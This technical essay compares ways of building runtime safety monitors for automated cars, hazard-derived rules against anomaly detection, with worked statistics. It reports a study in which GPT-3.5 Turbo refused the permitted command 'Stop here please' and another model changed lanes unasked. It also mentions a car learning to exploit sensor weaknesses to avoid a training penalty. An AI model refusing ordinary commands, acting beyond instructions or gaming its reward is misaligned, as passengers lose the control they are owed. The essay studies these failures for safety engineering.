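The result is a list of hazards and safety goals for an early design phase, and turning it into a monitor would take further work. Engineers must then link the hazards to particular functions, and Graubohm and colleagues concede that manual examination can misjudge or omit relevant hazards. The desired behaviour is also written for a known scene, but at runtime the car would first have to identify which scene it is in.

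### From losses to runtime checks

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) applies more directly to a monitor. Nancy Leveson developed it on the premise that accidents result from inadequate control, whereas older methods look for chains of component failures. *RL-STPA* (2026) sets out its five steps. Analysts define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, work out why those might occur, and derive requirements. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explicitly defines unsafe control actions to include cases where a missing action is unsafe.

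Gautham and colleagues used the analysis to derive runtime checks for an automatic emergency braking system. The losses they consider are injury, property damage and loss of reputation. One hazard is an unsafe distance to the most important object ahead, and negating it gives the constraint that the car must always keep a safe distance.

The control structure shows which component commands which. The braking controller sends a braking signal to the brakes and a status signal to the speed controller, so that the speed controller knows to release the throttle. For each signal the analysts consider what happens if the controller

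- does not send it;
- sends it when it should not;
- sends it too early, too late or out of order;
- stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

In one loss scenario, the car brakes and accelerates at once. The speed controller may fail to respond to the braking status signal, the signal may arrive late, or the braking controller may never update it. Each cause has its own check where it arises. For the first, the throttle must be released whenever the status shows braking. For the second, successive messages must arrive within a set time. For the third, the status must show braking if the car decelerates by more than a set amount.

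When the researchers corrupted the status signal in simulation, the distance to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 m after four seconds, below the safe minimum of 2.4 m. The monitor at the braking controller had detected the fault much earlier. The monitors on the network and at the speed controller detected nothing, since both parts were working as specified. In a second test, an attacker's messages delayed the sensor data, and the network monitor raised the alarm well before the monitor at the braking controller.

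Each of these alarms can be traced back through a cause and an unsafe control action to a hazard and a loss, as the hazard-analysis view requires. There is less evidence that the alarms work. The researchers injected faults that their own analysis had predicted, so the tests cannot show whether the analysis missed any.

The first unsafe control action on their list also has a gap. It covers a controller that fails to brake when an object is approaching *and the controller detects an imminent collision*. If the sensors miss the object, the controller detects no collision, so its failure to brake does not match the description. Case C involves the same kind of error, because the driving function acts consistently on a wrong picture of the road.

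### A check for case C

For the invented car, the derivation could run as follows.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | injury in a collision |
| Hazard | too little space between the car and an oncoming vehicle |
| Constraint | the car must keep enough space |
| Unsafe control action | the driving function steers towards the opposite lane while an oncoming vehicle is near |
| Loss scenario | it mistakes a shining tar seam for a lane marking |
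| Runtime check | while an oncoming vehicle is less than 4 seconds away, the sideways gap between the two paths must be at least 0.6 m |

Checking the gap is a better choice here than checking the cause, because nobody can list everything that a learned model might mistake for paint. To check the cause, the engineers could, for example, have compared the detected markings with a map.

In the earlier timing example, a collision became possible once the car had moved 0.9 m, so suppose the gap is normally 0.9 m. At a drift of 0.6 m/s, the gap falls below 0.6 m after 0.5 seconds. Sampling adds 0.1 seconds and the back-up steering adds 0.4, so the total is 1.0 second of the 1.5 available, compared with the 1.25 seconds the learned monitor needed.

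Case A passes the check because no oncoming vehicle is near. Case B needs a separate rule. If that rule requires at least 1 m between the car and the cyclist, a car that starts 1.2 m away and drifts 0.3 m closer violates it. Together, the two rules classify all four cases correctly, which no threshold on the learned monitor's score could do.

Rules based on hazard analysis still produce false alarms. A shift of 0.3 m is two standard deviations of ordinary wandering, so about one reading in 44 would break the gap rule while an oncoming vehicle is near. The learned monitor, with its threshold lowered to 0.30 m, had a false alarm rate of about one in 22 at all times. Hazard analysis establishes that the car needs a gap, but engineers still have to choose figures such as 0.6 m and 4 seconds.

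The rule also depends on the oncoming vehicle's position. If the monitor gets that position from the same camera, the low sun that made the tar seam shine may also hide the vehicle, and the check would then raise no alarm. Radar would help, but for many other hazards the monitor needs to recognise what an object is, which requires learned perception.

### Perception without a complete specification

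ISO 26262 expects engineers to verify every refinement of a component against its specification, so that they can trace the finished software back to the hazards. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) argues that learned perception lacks a complete specification, and that a training set cannot fully replace one in this process because it is always incomplete.

Salay and colleagues give part of the reply themselves. A high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" can still be complete and traceable to a hazard. Engineers can specify what the training data must contain. They can also write partial specifications. For example, if no pedestrian is more than 9 feet tall, a monitor can reject any taller detection.

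Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a partial specification in a driving simulator. It requires the detector to keep its confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames for any object it classifies as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead. In 100 difficult scenarios, with rain, fog, glare and half-hidden pedestrians, the detector failed this requirement in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 per cent.

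In the two missed cases, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule did not apply because it covers only objects that the detector labels as pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose another rule, under which no true pedestrian may be labelled a statue. Checking this rule requires the true label, which a simulator can supply, but on the road the monitor has only the detector's label. The researchers also counted failures by the same property that the monitor checks, so the 29 out of 31 does not measure what share of dangerous situations the monitor would catch. They themselves write that such a monitor is "only as good as its specifications".

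A newer reply is to write the rules in terms of the learned representation. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, start from embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a trained network condenses images so that similar scenes get similar numbers. An engineer supplies reference images of a concept. The concept counts as present at time *t* if

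min<sub>*g*</sub> *d*(*z<sub>t</sub>*, *z<sub>g</sub>*) ≤ *ε*,

where *z<sub>t</sub>* is the embedding of the current image, the *z<sub>g</sub>* are those of the reference images, *d* is a distance and *ε* a threshold. Operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" combine these conditions into rules about sequences of events. For case C, the reference images could show the view from a car that has strayed into the opposite lane, and the rule would be that the current view must never come close to them. Nobody would have to define a lane marking.

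The threshold comes from labelled recordings. One version balances misses against false alarms, and the other uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps the share of missed events below a chosen level. In a simulated navigation task, conformal prediction raised the share of true events detected from 83 to 93 per cent, while the share of detections that were correct fell from 87 to 79 per cent. The guarantee holds only if new observations come from the same distribution as the recordings, so it gives no assurance in unfamiliar scenes.

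Kapoor and colleagues also compared their rules with two detectors that learn what successful runs look like and score departures from them. This compares the two senses of deviation almost directly. They used the F1 score, which combines both kinds of error and is 1 at best. Over three simulated robot-arm tasks, the rules averaged 0.817 and the detectors 0.790 and 0.751, though on one task the better detector scored 0.992 to the rules' 0.961. Naming the concept therefore gave a modest advantage, and none of the tests involved road vehicles. The method also fails if the network places two different concepts close together. An engineer can trace the choice of reference images to a safety goal, but it is harder to explain why a particular image lies within the threshold.

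### Harm without a malfunction

Salay and colleagues' other main objection is to ISO 26262's definition of a hazard, which is tied to malfunctioning behaviour. A driver who trusts the automation too much, for example, may stop watching the road even though nothing has malfunctioned. They recommend a broader definition that includes harm from the interaction between people and vehicles. Some failures that seem peculiar to machine learning already fit the existing definition. A car might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors to avoid the penalty for driving too close to others, but engineers can trace this to a fault in the reward function used in training.

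*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives a plainer example. ISO 26262 covers potholes only if the item definition requires the car to adapt to bad road surfaces. Without that requirement, a car that hits a pothole at full speed has not malfunctioned, so the hazard analysis produces no safety goal for a monitor to enforce.

ISO 21448 now addresses much of this. It defines hazards in terms of the vehicle's dangerous behaviour and covers both insufficient specifications and foreseeable misuse. ISO/PAS 8800 adopts the recommendation to specify training data. Driverless vehicles have no driver who could overtrust the system, although passengers and remote operators can make similar mistakes.

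Salay and colleagues advised against end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving commands. Any internal structure emerges during training and can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain the network, so there are no stable components to analyse. Developers have built such systems anyway, as Alpamayo 1.5 illustrates. *UniSTPA* (2025) finds that STPA studies of automated driving have mostly examined separate modules and have not comprehensively analysed end-to-end systems. A check on the gap to an oncoming car still works for an end-to-end system, because it concerns the vehicle's motion, but checks on the signals between modules, like those for the braking controller, cannot be applied because the system has no separate modules.

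### Harm other than crashes

Koopman and Widen argue that the definitions remain too narrow for cars without drivers, even with ISO 21448. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later counted 74. In some such incidents, the car had blocked the road by stopping to reduce the risk of a crash. No case definitively led to an injury, but delaying a fire engine puts people elsewhere at risk. Such a stop would count as a success for the monitor in a hazard analysis that considers only collisions.

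Koopman and Widen argue that reducing total harm is not enough to make automated driving acceptably safe. In one of their hypothetical cases, automation halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. They therefore propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of safety constraints. Low overall risk would normally be one constraint, and others could come from traffic law, ethics or the people affected. They would also count damage to property and the environment, injury to animals and harm to society at large as losses.

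This changes the rules a monitor checks more than the method for deriving them. One of their examples requires the car to leave the travel lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is near, whatever the software's estimate of the collision risk. Engineers can derive a runtime check from that rule just as they can from a safety goal. STPA already lets them choose which losses to consider, and the braking example included reputation. But a monitor in a single car can't check some constraints. Eleven of the 74 incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district, and that pattern can be detected only by looking across a fleet.

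### From a vehicle-level target to an error rate

Even if the list of hazards is complete and the goals are agreed, engineers still need to know how often a component may fail. Werling and colleagues describe the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They write that ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's risk target down into performance requirements for components but is vague about how to do so, and they consider this the standard's most important shortcoming. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that this breakdown has already been done.

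The gap matters because no perception system is perfect. A system required to detect every pedestrian within 50 m, with an error of at most 1 m, will fail some tests however much engineers improve it. ISO 26262 follows the principle that every error should be resolved, so it offers no way to decide when failures are rare enough. The same problem arises for a monitor in case C, because the safety goal forbids the drift but does not specify how many drifts the monitor may miss.

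Their reply is to calculate the rate from the design. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate their failure probabilities as *p*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1002, *p*<sub>2</sub> = 2/1002 and *p*<sub>3</sub> = 3/1002. The system fails if two or more sensors fail, so

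*p* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> − 2*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>.

To support the same estimate, testing the whole system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If dense fog made all three fail in one encounter in 10,000, the true failure probability would be about ten times the calculated one, and 1,000 encounters would probably not include such a failure.

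### Language models in the control loop

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in how the standards cover vehicles that large language models help to control. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source program that transcribes a spoken command and has a language model choose the script that moves the car. They gave each of four models 30 commands.

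GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please". It was the fastest of the four, with an average of 1.8 seconds from speech to action. One response from a system using Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 105 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel almost 1.5 km. In another run, an instruction to slow down and move to the right lane was transcribed as blank text, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change to the left lane. Feakins and colleagues present these results as proof that such failures can happen, but do not estimate how often they do, and the response times will soon be out of date.

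The gaps they identify are likely to last longer. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which is the extent to which a system behaves in line with human values and the intent behind it. The standards' approach to learned components depends on control over training data, which a carmaker that buys a general-purpose model does not have. Feakins and colleagues had to leave the part of their safety argument about a safety monitor incomplete because it was unclear how the monitor would work.

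Hazard analysis can at least classify the failures. In the refusal, the controller fails to provide a control action. The 105-second response comes too late, and the lane change is an action the controller should not have provided. Catching the refusal at runtime is harder, because the monitor would also have to interpret the command. Talk2Drive's simple keyword rules did select the stop script for "Stop here please", but they responded to "Please speed up" with a lane change.

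### Scenarios that nobody listed

A workshop can analyse only the hazards its members think of. Koopman and Widen argue that road hazards may be heavy-tailed, with a great many kinds, each very rare. If there were 10,000 kinds and a car met each once in a billion kilometres, it would meet one of them about every 100,000 kilometres. A test fleet that drove ten million kilometres would encounter only about 100 of the 10,000, and fixing all of those would barely change the total risk. ISO 21448 provides for later improvements, but Koopman and Widen read it as still presuming that the risk is acceptable at first release.

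Defenders of hazard analysis can answer that a list of hazards is much shorter than a list of scenarios. The gap rule for case C applies regardless of what caused the car's error. A rule against driving into solid objects covers even a carnival float that nobody anticipated, as long as the sensors detect it.

Some events also seem unforeseeable only because nobody asked the right question. In one incident that Koopman and Widen describe, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but hit the person. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. The company portrayed this as a freak event. Koopman and Widen reply that a vehicle that has just struck a pedestrian should not move until it has established where the person is. An STPA analyst who asked when pulling over could cause harm might well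 have reached that rule without foreseeing the first collision.

For the remaining hazards, UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires manufacturers to track safety indicators in the field and keep correcting the system. This helps only after a car has first encountered the hazard, and the general rules may also fail in that first encounter. Koopman and Widen give the example of a construction worker in yellow when the training data contain too few people in yellow clothing. The perception model may not recognize the worker as a person, in which case the car would not apply its rule about keeping clear of people.

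## The view that departure from normal driving is itself the warning

Even if the driving function does not recognise the construction worker in yellow as a person, a learned nominal model might flag the scene because little in its training data resembles that scene. Nobody would have had to anticipate yellow clothing. On the second view, the deviation itself is therefore the warning.

Recorded hazards, like lists of hazards, are incomplete. In *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors*, Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) point out that a detector trained on labelled accidents needs many examples, that each accident puts people at risk, and that a new kind can always occur later. They therefore train their detector only on driving in which nothing went wrong, which is easy to record and needs no labels.

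Another argument for this view is that missing evidence of safety is reason enough for caution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that safety claims are conditional on the operational design domain (ODD), so nobody can assume they hold once the car has left it. Suppose a manufacturer has driven 30 million kilometres without a harmful event, but none of them in snow. Its cars may well drive perfectly in snow, but those kilometres are no evidence that they will.

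Unfamiliar input is a reason to be less confident in a model, but models can also fail on familiar input, so familiarity is not a reason for confidence. An example from Hodge and colleagues illustrates this. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training images may contain too few examples of it. A monitor could flag both signs as unfamiliar. But a model can also fail to learn a sign that its training data covered adequately, and then the monitor has nothing unusual to detect. Bogdoll (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, looked for model failures by comparing two models trained for the same task in different ways. Their disagreements revealed failures "most often in seemingly normal situations".

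### Distance from the average

The simplest baseline is the one in the invented car. Its score is the standardised residual

*z* = (*y* − *ŷ*) / *σ*,

where *y* is the observed value, *ŷ* the predicted one and *σ* the standard deviation of past prediction errors. The figure of 0.27 per cent of readings beyond three standard deviations holds only if the errors follow a normal distribution. For an unknown distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees no more than that at most one ninth of readings, or 11 per cent, lie that far out.

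A monitor that watches several quantities can combine them in the Mahalanobis distance *D*:

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> *Σ*<sup>−1</sup> (*x* − *μ*).

Here *x* is the list of current readings, *μ* the list of their averages in ordinary driving, and *Σ* the covariance matrix, which records how much each quantity varies and how they vary together. For two quantities with standardised residuals *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> and correlation *ρ*, the formula becomes

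*D*² = (*z*<sub>1</sub>² − 2*ρz*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>²) / (1 − *ρ*²).

In case B, the car is 0.3 m closer to the cyclist than predicted, so *z*<sub>1</sub> = 2. A car that has wandered to one side usually steers back, so suppose that position and steering have a correlation of −0.8. If the steering is 1.5 standard deviations away from the cyclist, *D* is 2.0, which is unremarkable, but if it is 1.5 standard deviations *towards* the cyclist, *D* is 5.5. For two normally distributed quantities, a limit of 3.44 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.27 per cent. This monitor would therefore catch case B although neither reading is unusual by itself, but it would raise the same alarm if there were no cyclist.

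The false-alarm rate now depends on the quantities being *jointly* normal and on a good estimate of the covariance matrix *Σ*. These requirements are manageable for position and steering, but for 1,000 internal features of a neural network, *Σ* has 500,500 distinct entries to estimate.

### Limits on image properties

Engineers can set limits without assuming a particular distribution. They might measure the brightness of 10,000 ordinary images, sort the values, and use the fifth-lowest and fifth-highest as limits. Another ordinary image falls outside these limits with a probability of 10 in 10,001, or about 0.1 per cent, whatever the distribution.

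This result requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 10,001 images is equally probable, so the new image is equally likely to take any rank. Exchangeability fails if the 10,000 images come from July and the new one comes from a November evening.

Limits on brightness, contrast or sharpness are easy to explain to an assessor, and they detect a dirty lens or failing light. With limits on ten such properties, the combined false-alarm rate can reach 1 per cent. An image of an overturned lorry in good light passes all ten checks if its brightness, contrast and other measured properties are ordinary.

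### Reconstruction error and a fitted threshold

An autoencoder can respond to the content of the image. SelfOracle, the monitor that Yu and colleagues later ran on images from Alpamayo 1.5, is an early example. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained it on simulated laps in good conditions. Its score is the average squared difference between the camera image *x* and the reconstruction *x*′:

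*d*(*x*, *x*′) = (1 / *WHC*) Σ (*x* − *x*′)²,

where the sum runs over all *W* × *H* pixels and *C* colour channels.

If the individual pixel errors are roughly normal, the sum of their squares roughly follows a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with two parameters. Stocco and colleagues fit this curve to the errors from ordinary driving and choose an acceptable false-alarm rate *ε*. The threshold is

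*θ* = *F*<sup>−1</sup>(1 − *ε*),

where *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the fitted curve. In one of their examples the shape parameter is 15 and the rate parameter 392. The average error is then 15/392, or 0.038, and an *ε* of 1 per cent puts the threshold at about 0.065. To keep a single odd frame from raising an alarm, SelfOracle compares the average error over several frames with the threshold.

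The threshold is correct only if the curve also fits the largest errors, which are the rarest. A set of 100,000 errors contains about 1,000 above a 1 per cent threshold, which is enough to check the fit, but probably none above a one-in-a-million threshold.

On the training tracks in the original weather, the best-performing autoencoder raised false alarms in 4.6 per cent of windows at *ε* = 5 per cent and in 0.2 per cent at *ε* = 1 per cent. A window is 30 frames, or about three seconds, so these rates mean roughly 55 and 2.4 false alarms an hour. At the looser threshold, the monitor anticipated 77 per cent of crashes and departures from the road, and at the stricter one 56 per cent. (The paper's introduction pairs the 77 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but its results table does not support this.)

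A low reconstruction error doesn't prove that an image resembles the training data, because a well-trained autoencoder can also reconstruct things that were absent from that data. A high error may come from fine detail, such as foliage, that has no effect on the driving. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos therefore weights each pixel's error by how much that pixel influences the driving function's output.

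### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods apply the counting argument to any score, including a reconstruction error. Engineers set aside *n* ordinary examples that they did not use for training and compute their scores *α*<sub>1</sub>, …, *α*<sub>n</sub>. A new input with score *α* receives the p-value

*p* = (1 + number of *α*<sub>i</sub> ≥ *α*) / (*n* + 1).

If 19 of 1,999 calibration examples score at least as high as the new input, *p* is 20/2,000, or 0.01. If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration examples, the probability that *p* is at most *ε* is itself at most *ε*. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor. A score that ignored the road would still have the guaranteed false-alarm rate, but it would detect nothing.

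The guarantee also limits the false-alarm rate only on average over all ordinary driving, and it does not limit misses. If tunnels make up 1 per cent of the calibration images, a monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate could raise an alarm throughout every tunnel and nowhere else.

The number of calibration examples limits how rare the alarms can be. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used 2,040 calibration images for a simulated emergency braking system. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/2,041. At 20 frames a second, a monitor that raises an alarm only at that value can still produce about 35 false alarms an hour. (Cai and Koutsoukos leave out the two ones in the formula, so an image stranger than all 2,040 gets a p-value of zero, and the exact guarantee no longer holds.)

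### Accumulating p-values over time

One small p-value means little, but a run of them is informative. A martingale turns the run into a single number, much like the capital of a gambler who bets at fair odds that small p-values will come up. The gambler starts with 1, and each p-value multiplies the capital by *b p*<sup>*b*−1</sup>, where *b* is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance:

*M*<sub>N</sub> = ∏ *b p*<sub>i</sub><sup>*b*−1</sup>.

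If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each factor averages exactly 1, so the capital does not grow on average. With *b* = 0.5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves the capital unchanged, one of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and one of 1 halves it. Ten p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply it by almost 10 million. Under the same assumption, the probability that the capital ever reaches a level *c* is at most 1/*c* (Ville's inequality). Cai and Koutsoukos average the capital over all values of *b* to avoid choosing one.

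Successive camera frames break the assumption because they are so alike. Cai and Koutsoukos note that the martingale would then keep growing even in ordinary driving, and they try two remedies. The first is to restrict the martingale to a short sliding window and treat the frames within it as exchangeable, although they concede that the p-values may not be independent. The second is to have the autoencoder generate several reconstructions of the same image and give each one a p-value. But ten reconstructions of one odd image tend to have similarly large errors, so they aren't ten separate pieces of evidence. In one ordinary run, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly, which made the p-values small for a while.

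In the second version, a cumulative sum test (CUSUM) follows the martingale:

*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *M*<sub>t−1</sub> − *δ*).

The monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*. Each frame, it subtracts the allowance *δ* from *S*, so *S* falls when the evidence is weak. Because *M* can become very large, the experiments use its logarithm. In one setting, *δ* = 6 and *τ* = 156. If the logarithm stays at 20, *S* grows by 14 a frame and passes the threshold after 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds. If the logarithm reaches 30 for a single frame and then returns to zero, *S* rises to 24 and is back at zero four frames later.

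The theory of p-values does not determine *δ* or *τ*, so Cai and Koutsoukos searched for settings with a short detection delay. Several settings caused no false alarms in 108 ordinary runs and detected all 92 runs in which the simulated rain was heavier than any in the training data, with average delays of 13 to 20 frames. If the ordinary runs each lasted about seven seconds, like one the paper describes, they add up to less than 13 minutes of driving. Zero false alarms in that time is compatible with a true rate of 14 an hour.

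### Self-supervised detectors and world models

Newer detectors keep the same statistical methods but learn the baseline differently. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) uses a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) to learn from the perception system's list of tracked objects, which gives each object's position, speed and orientation over time. During training, which needs no labels, the method blanks out four time steps of an object's track. One network encodes the incomplete track, a slowly updated copy encodes the complete one, and a small predictor infers the encodings of the missing steps from the encoded incomplete track. Because the network predicts encodings rather than raw measurements, it can ignore irrelevant detail.

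The encoder condenses each track into 32 numbers, and a standard outlier detector compares them with those of the training tracks. The test used real recordings with artificial errors, mostly a single speed reading that was wrong by about 5 m/s. The detector found 23.4 per cent of the corrupted tracks at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and 52.9 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent. To find 95 per cent, it had to flag more than half of the sound tracks as well. Even at the 1 per cent rate, a car that tracks 1,000 objects an hour would record ten false alarms an hour.

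The framework takes its definition of an anomaly from ISO 21448. It treats data from development and testing as known, and therefore normal, and everything else as unknown, and therefore anomalous. Of the standard's four areas, 1 and 2 are normal and 3 and 4 are anomalous. But area 2 contains known hazardous scenarios and area 4 contains unknown harmless ones, so the definition classifies scenarios by familiarity, regardless of danger. That is acceptable for the intended use because the framework flags objects for engineers to examine later and doesn't intervene in the driving. This fits the standard's search for unknown hazards after a car is on sale.

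World models are a more ambitious baseline. Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, define one as a model that condenses sensor data into an internal state, predicts how the state will change given the car's actions, and can turn states back into sensor data. In their notation, with state *s*, action *a* and observation *o*, it consists of three probability distributions:

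- *p*(*s*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t−1</sub>, *a*<sub>t−1</sub>, *o*<sub>t</sub>) updates the state from a new observation;
- *p*(*s*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t−1</sub>, *a*<sub>t−1</sub>) predicts the state without one;
- *p*(*o*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>) reconstructs what the sensors should register.

Given the car's planned actions, the monitor samples several possible futures and compares them with what the sensors then record. Several futures are necessary because an oncoming car may turn or go straight, and the average of the two would match neither. A natural score is the distance from the sensor recording to the closest sampled future.

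Bogdoll and his co-authors proposed this as a concept, without experiments. His 2025 dissertation describes such a detector. It uses a world model trained on unlabelled camera and lidar data, and its test scenarios come from a simulator.

In case C, the planned actions fed to the world model include the mistaken steering, so the model may correctly predict the view of an approaching car. Prediction and observation then agree until the collision. This kind of monitor is therefore better suited to detecting unexpected events outside the car than the driving function's own errors.

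### How often an alarm is right

At 20 frames a second, a monitor checks 72,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per frame produces 72 false alarms an hour.

Hazards are also rare. Suppose that one frame in 100,000 is hazardous, and that a detector flags 95 per cent of hazardous frames and 1 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged frame is hazardous is

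*P* = *sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)) = 0.0000095 / 0.0100094 ≈ 0.00095,

where *s* = 0.95 is the sensitivity, *f* = 0.01 the false-alarm rate and *π* = 0.00001 the share of hazardous frames. About one alarm in 1,000 is right. Perfect sensitivity would barely change this. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one frame in 105,000.

Counting hazards instead of frames gives a similar result. A hazard that lasts two seconds spans 40 frames, so if one frame in 100,000 is hazardous, a hazard occurs about once every 56 hours of driving. In that time the detector also flags about 40,000 harmless frames.

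Defenders of the view can reply that the alarm only warns of a possible hazard. It raises the probability of one almost a hundredfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. At that probability, a response is worthwhile if the harm it prevents in the one real case outweighs the disruption and risk of 999 needless responses. Slowing from 50 to 45 km/h might meet that test, but an emergency stop in traffic would not. The arithmetic therefore supports mild responses or a second check, but not treating each deviation as unsafe.

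### What pooling frames changes

Requiring several flagged frames in a row would greatly reduce false alarms if errors in successive frames were independent. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per frame, five false alarms in a row would then have a probability of one in 10 billion, and such a run would occur about once in 16 years of continuous driving.

Real errors, however, persist across frames. Suppose that every false alarm comes from something like an unusual road sign, which stays in view for one second, or 20 frames. The 720 flagged frames an hour then form 36 groups of 20. A rule that requires five flagged frames in a row merges each group into a single alarm, which still leaves 36 false alarms an hour.

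The same applies to averaging. If each frame's score has variance *σ*² and any two frames have correlation *ρ*, the average of *k* frames has variance

*σ*² [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] / *k*.

Pooling ten independent frames reduces the standard deviation to 32 per cent of its original value, but if the frames have a correlation of 0.9, it falls only to 95 per cent. Pooling therefore removes brief noise, such as a flicker in the image, but has little effect on a harmless scene that stays unusual.

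Waiting for several readings in a row also takes time. In the earlier timing example, the invented car needed 1.25 of the 1.5 seconds available. Waiting for three readings adds 0.2 seconds, which is just in time, but waiting for four adds 0.3 seconds, which is too late.

Ji and colleagues pool evidence from three detectors that separately score the whole scene, the relative motion of pairs of road users, and the path of each road user. A Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate with each noisy measurement, merges the scores into one. They chose these three because each type of detector misses certain events. A distant collision occupies too few pixels to affect the whole-scene score, and in a low-speed collision each vehicle may move so smoothly that its path looks normal.

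### The four cases

With its simple baseline, the invented car gets cases C and D right and cases A and B wrong. Much of this is because its nominal model predicts position without using information about the surroundings. A model trained on recordings of how drivers position their cars near opening doors, cyclists and oncoming traffic might instead predict a shift of 0.9 m for the door. Beside a cyclist, it might predict a position 0.2 m further away than usual, with a standard deviation of only 0.10 m.

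| Case | Position alone | Position given the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| A: moves 0.9 m aside for a door | 6.0, false alarm | about 0, correctly quiet |
| B: drifts 0.3 m towards a cyclist | 2.0, miss | 5.0, correct alarm |
| C: moves 0.9 m towards an oncoming car | 6.0, correct alarm | 6.0, correct alarm |
| D: drives as usual | about 0, correctly quiet | about 0, correctly quiet |

The richer baseline classifies all four cases correctly, and it would also flag a car that drove straight at the open door. Careful drivers respond to danger, so a model that predicts their response contains indirect information about that danger. This is the best answer to the complaint that a nominal model does not account for danger.

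The improvement requires recordings with enough doors and cyclists for the model to learn the response, but they won't include many carnival floats. The richer baseline is therefore most reliable for common hazards, for which engineers could have written a rule, and least reliable for the unlisted ones that motivated this view. The improvement also requires the nominal model to perceive the surroundings correctly. If the model relies on the same misread lane markings as the driving function in case C, it may predict the same wrong path, and the score would then fall to about zero.

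### Unsafe habits in the training data

A nominal model learns whatever its training recordings contain, including mistakes. Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues observe that large collections of real driving data always include unlabelled anomalies, and that a detector trained on them may learn to treat those anomalies as normal.

Unsafe or erratic driving in the recordings can also make the warning threshold too high. Suppose that in 2 per cent of the invented car's recordings the driver passes a cyclist too closely, and that these recordings have the highest scores. A threshold at the 99th percentile flags only the top 1 per cent, so it misses half of the unsafe passes. A three-sigma threshold has a similar problem. If 95 per cent of position errors have a standard deviation of 0.15 m and 5 per cent come from erratic driving with a standard deviation of 0.60 m, the overall figure is almost 0.20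 m, which raises the threshold from 0.45 m to about 0.60 m.

Engineers can limit the effect of a few bad recordings by using statistics that extreme values hardly affect, such as the median. This doesn't work for a habit that most drivers share, such as speeding on a particular road, because the median driver speeds too. Filtering the recordings with safety rules would help, but somebody would have to list the hazards to write those rules, and the approach was meant to avoid that.

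Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues conclude that defining normality precisely requires full control over the training data, and they propose generating that data in a simulator, where engineers can specify the weather, the objects and the behaviour of every road user. This gives up one of the approach's main attractions, which is that the baseline can come from plentiful recordings of real roads.

### Drift after deployment

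Even a clean baseline becomes outdated when the inputs change. Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs *p*(*x*) changes while the relation *p*(*y* | *x*) between an input and its correct label stays the same. A camera mounting may loosen and vibrate, rain may be heavier than the designers expected, or a system trained on daytime images may have to work at night.

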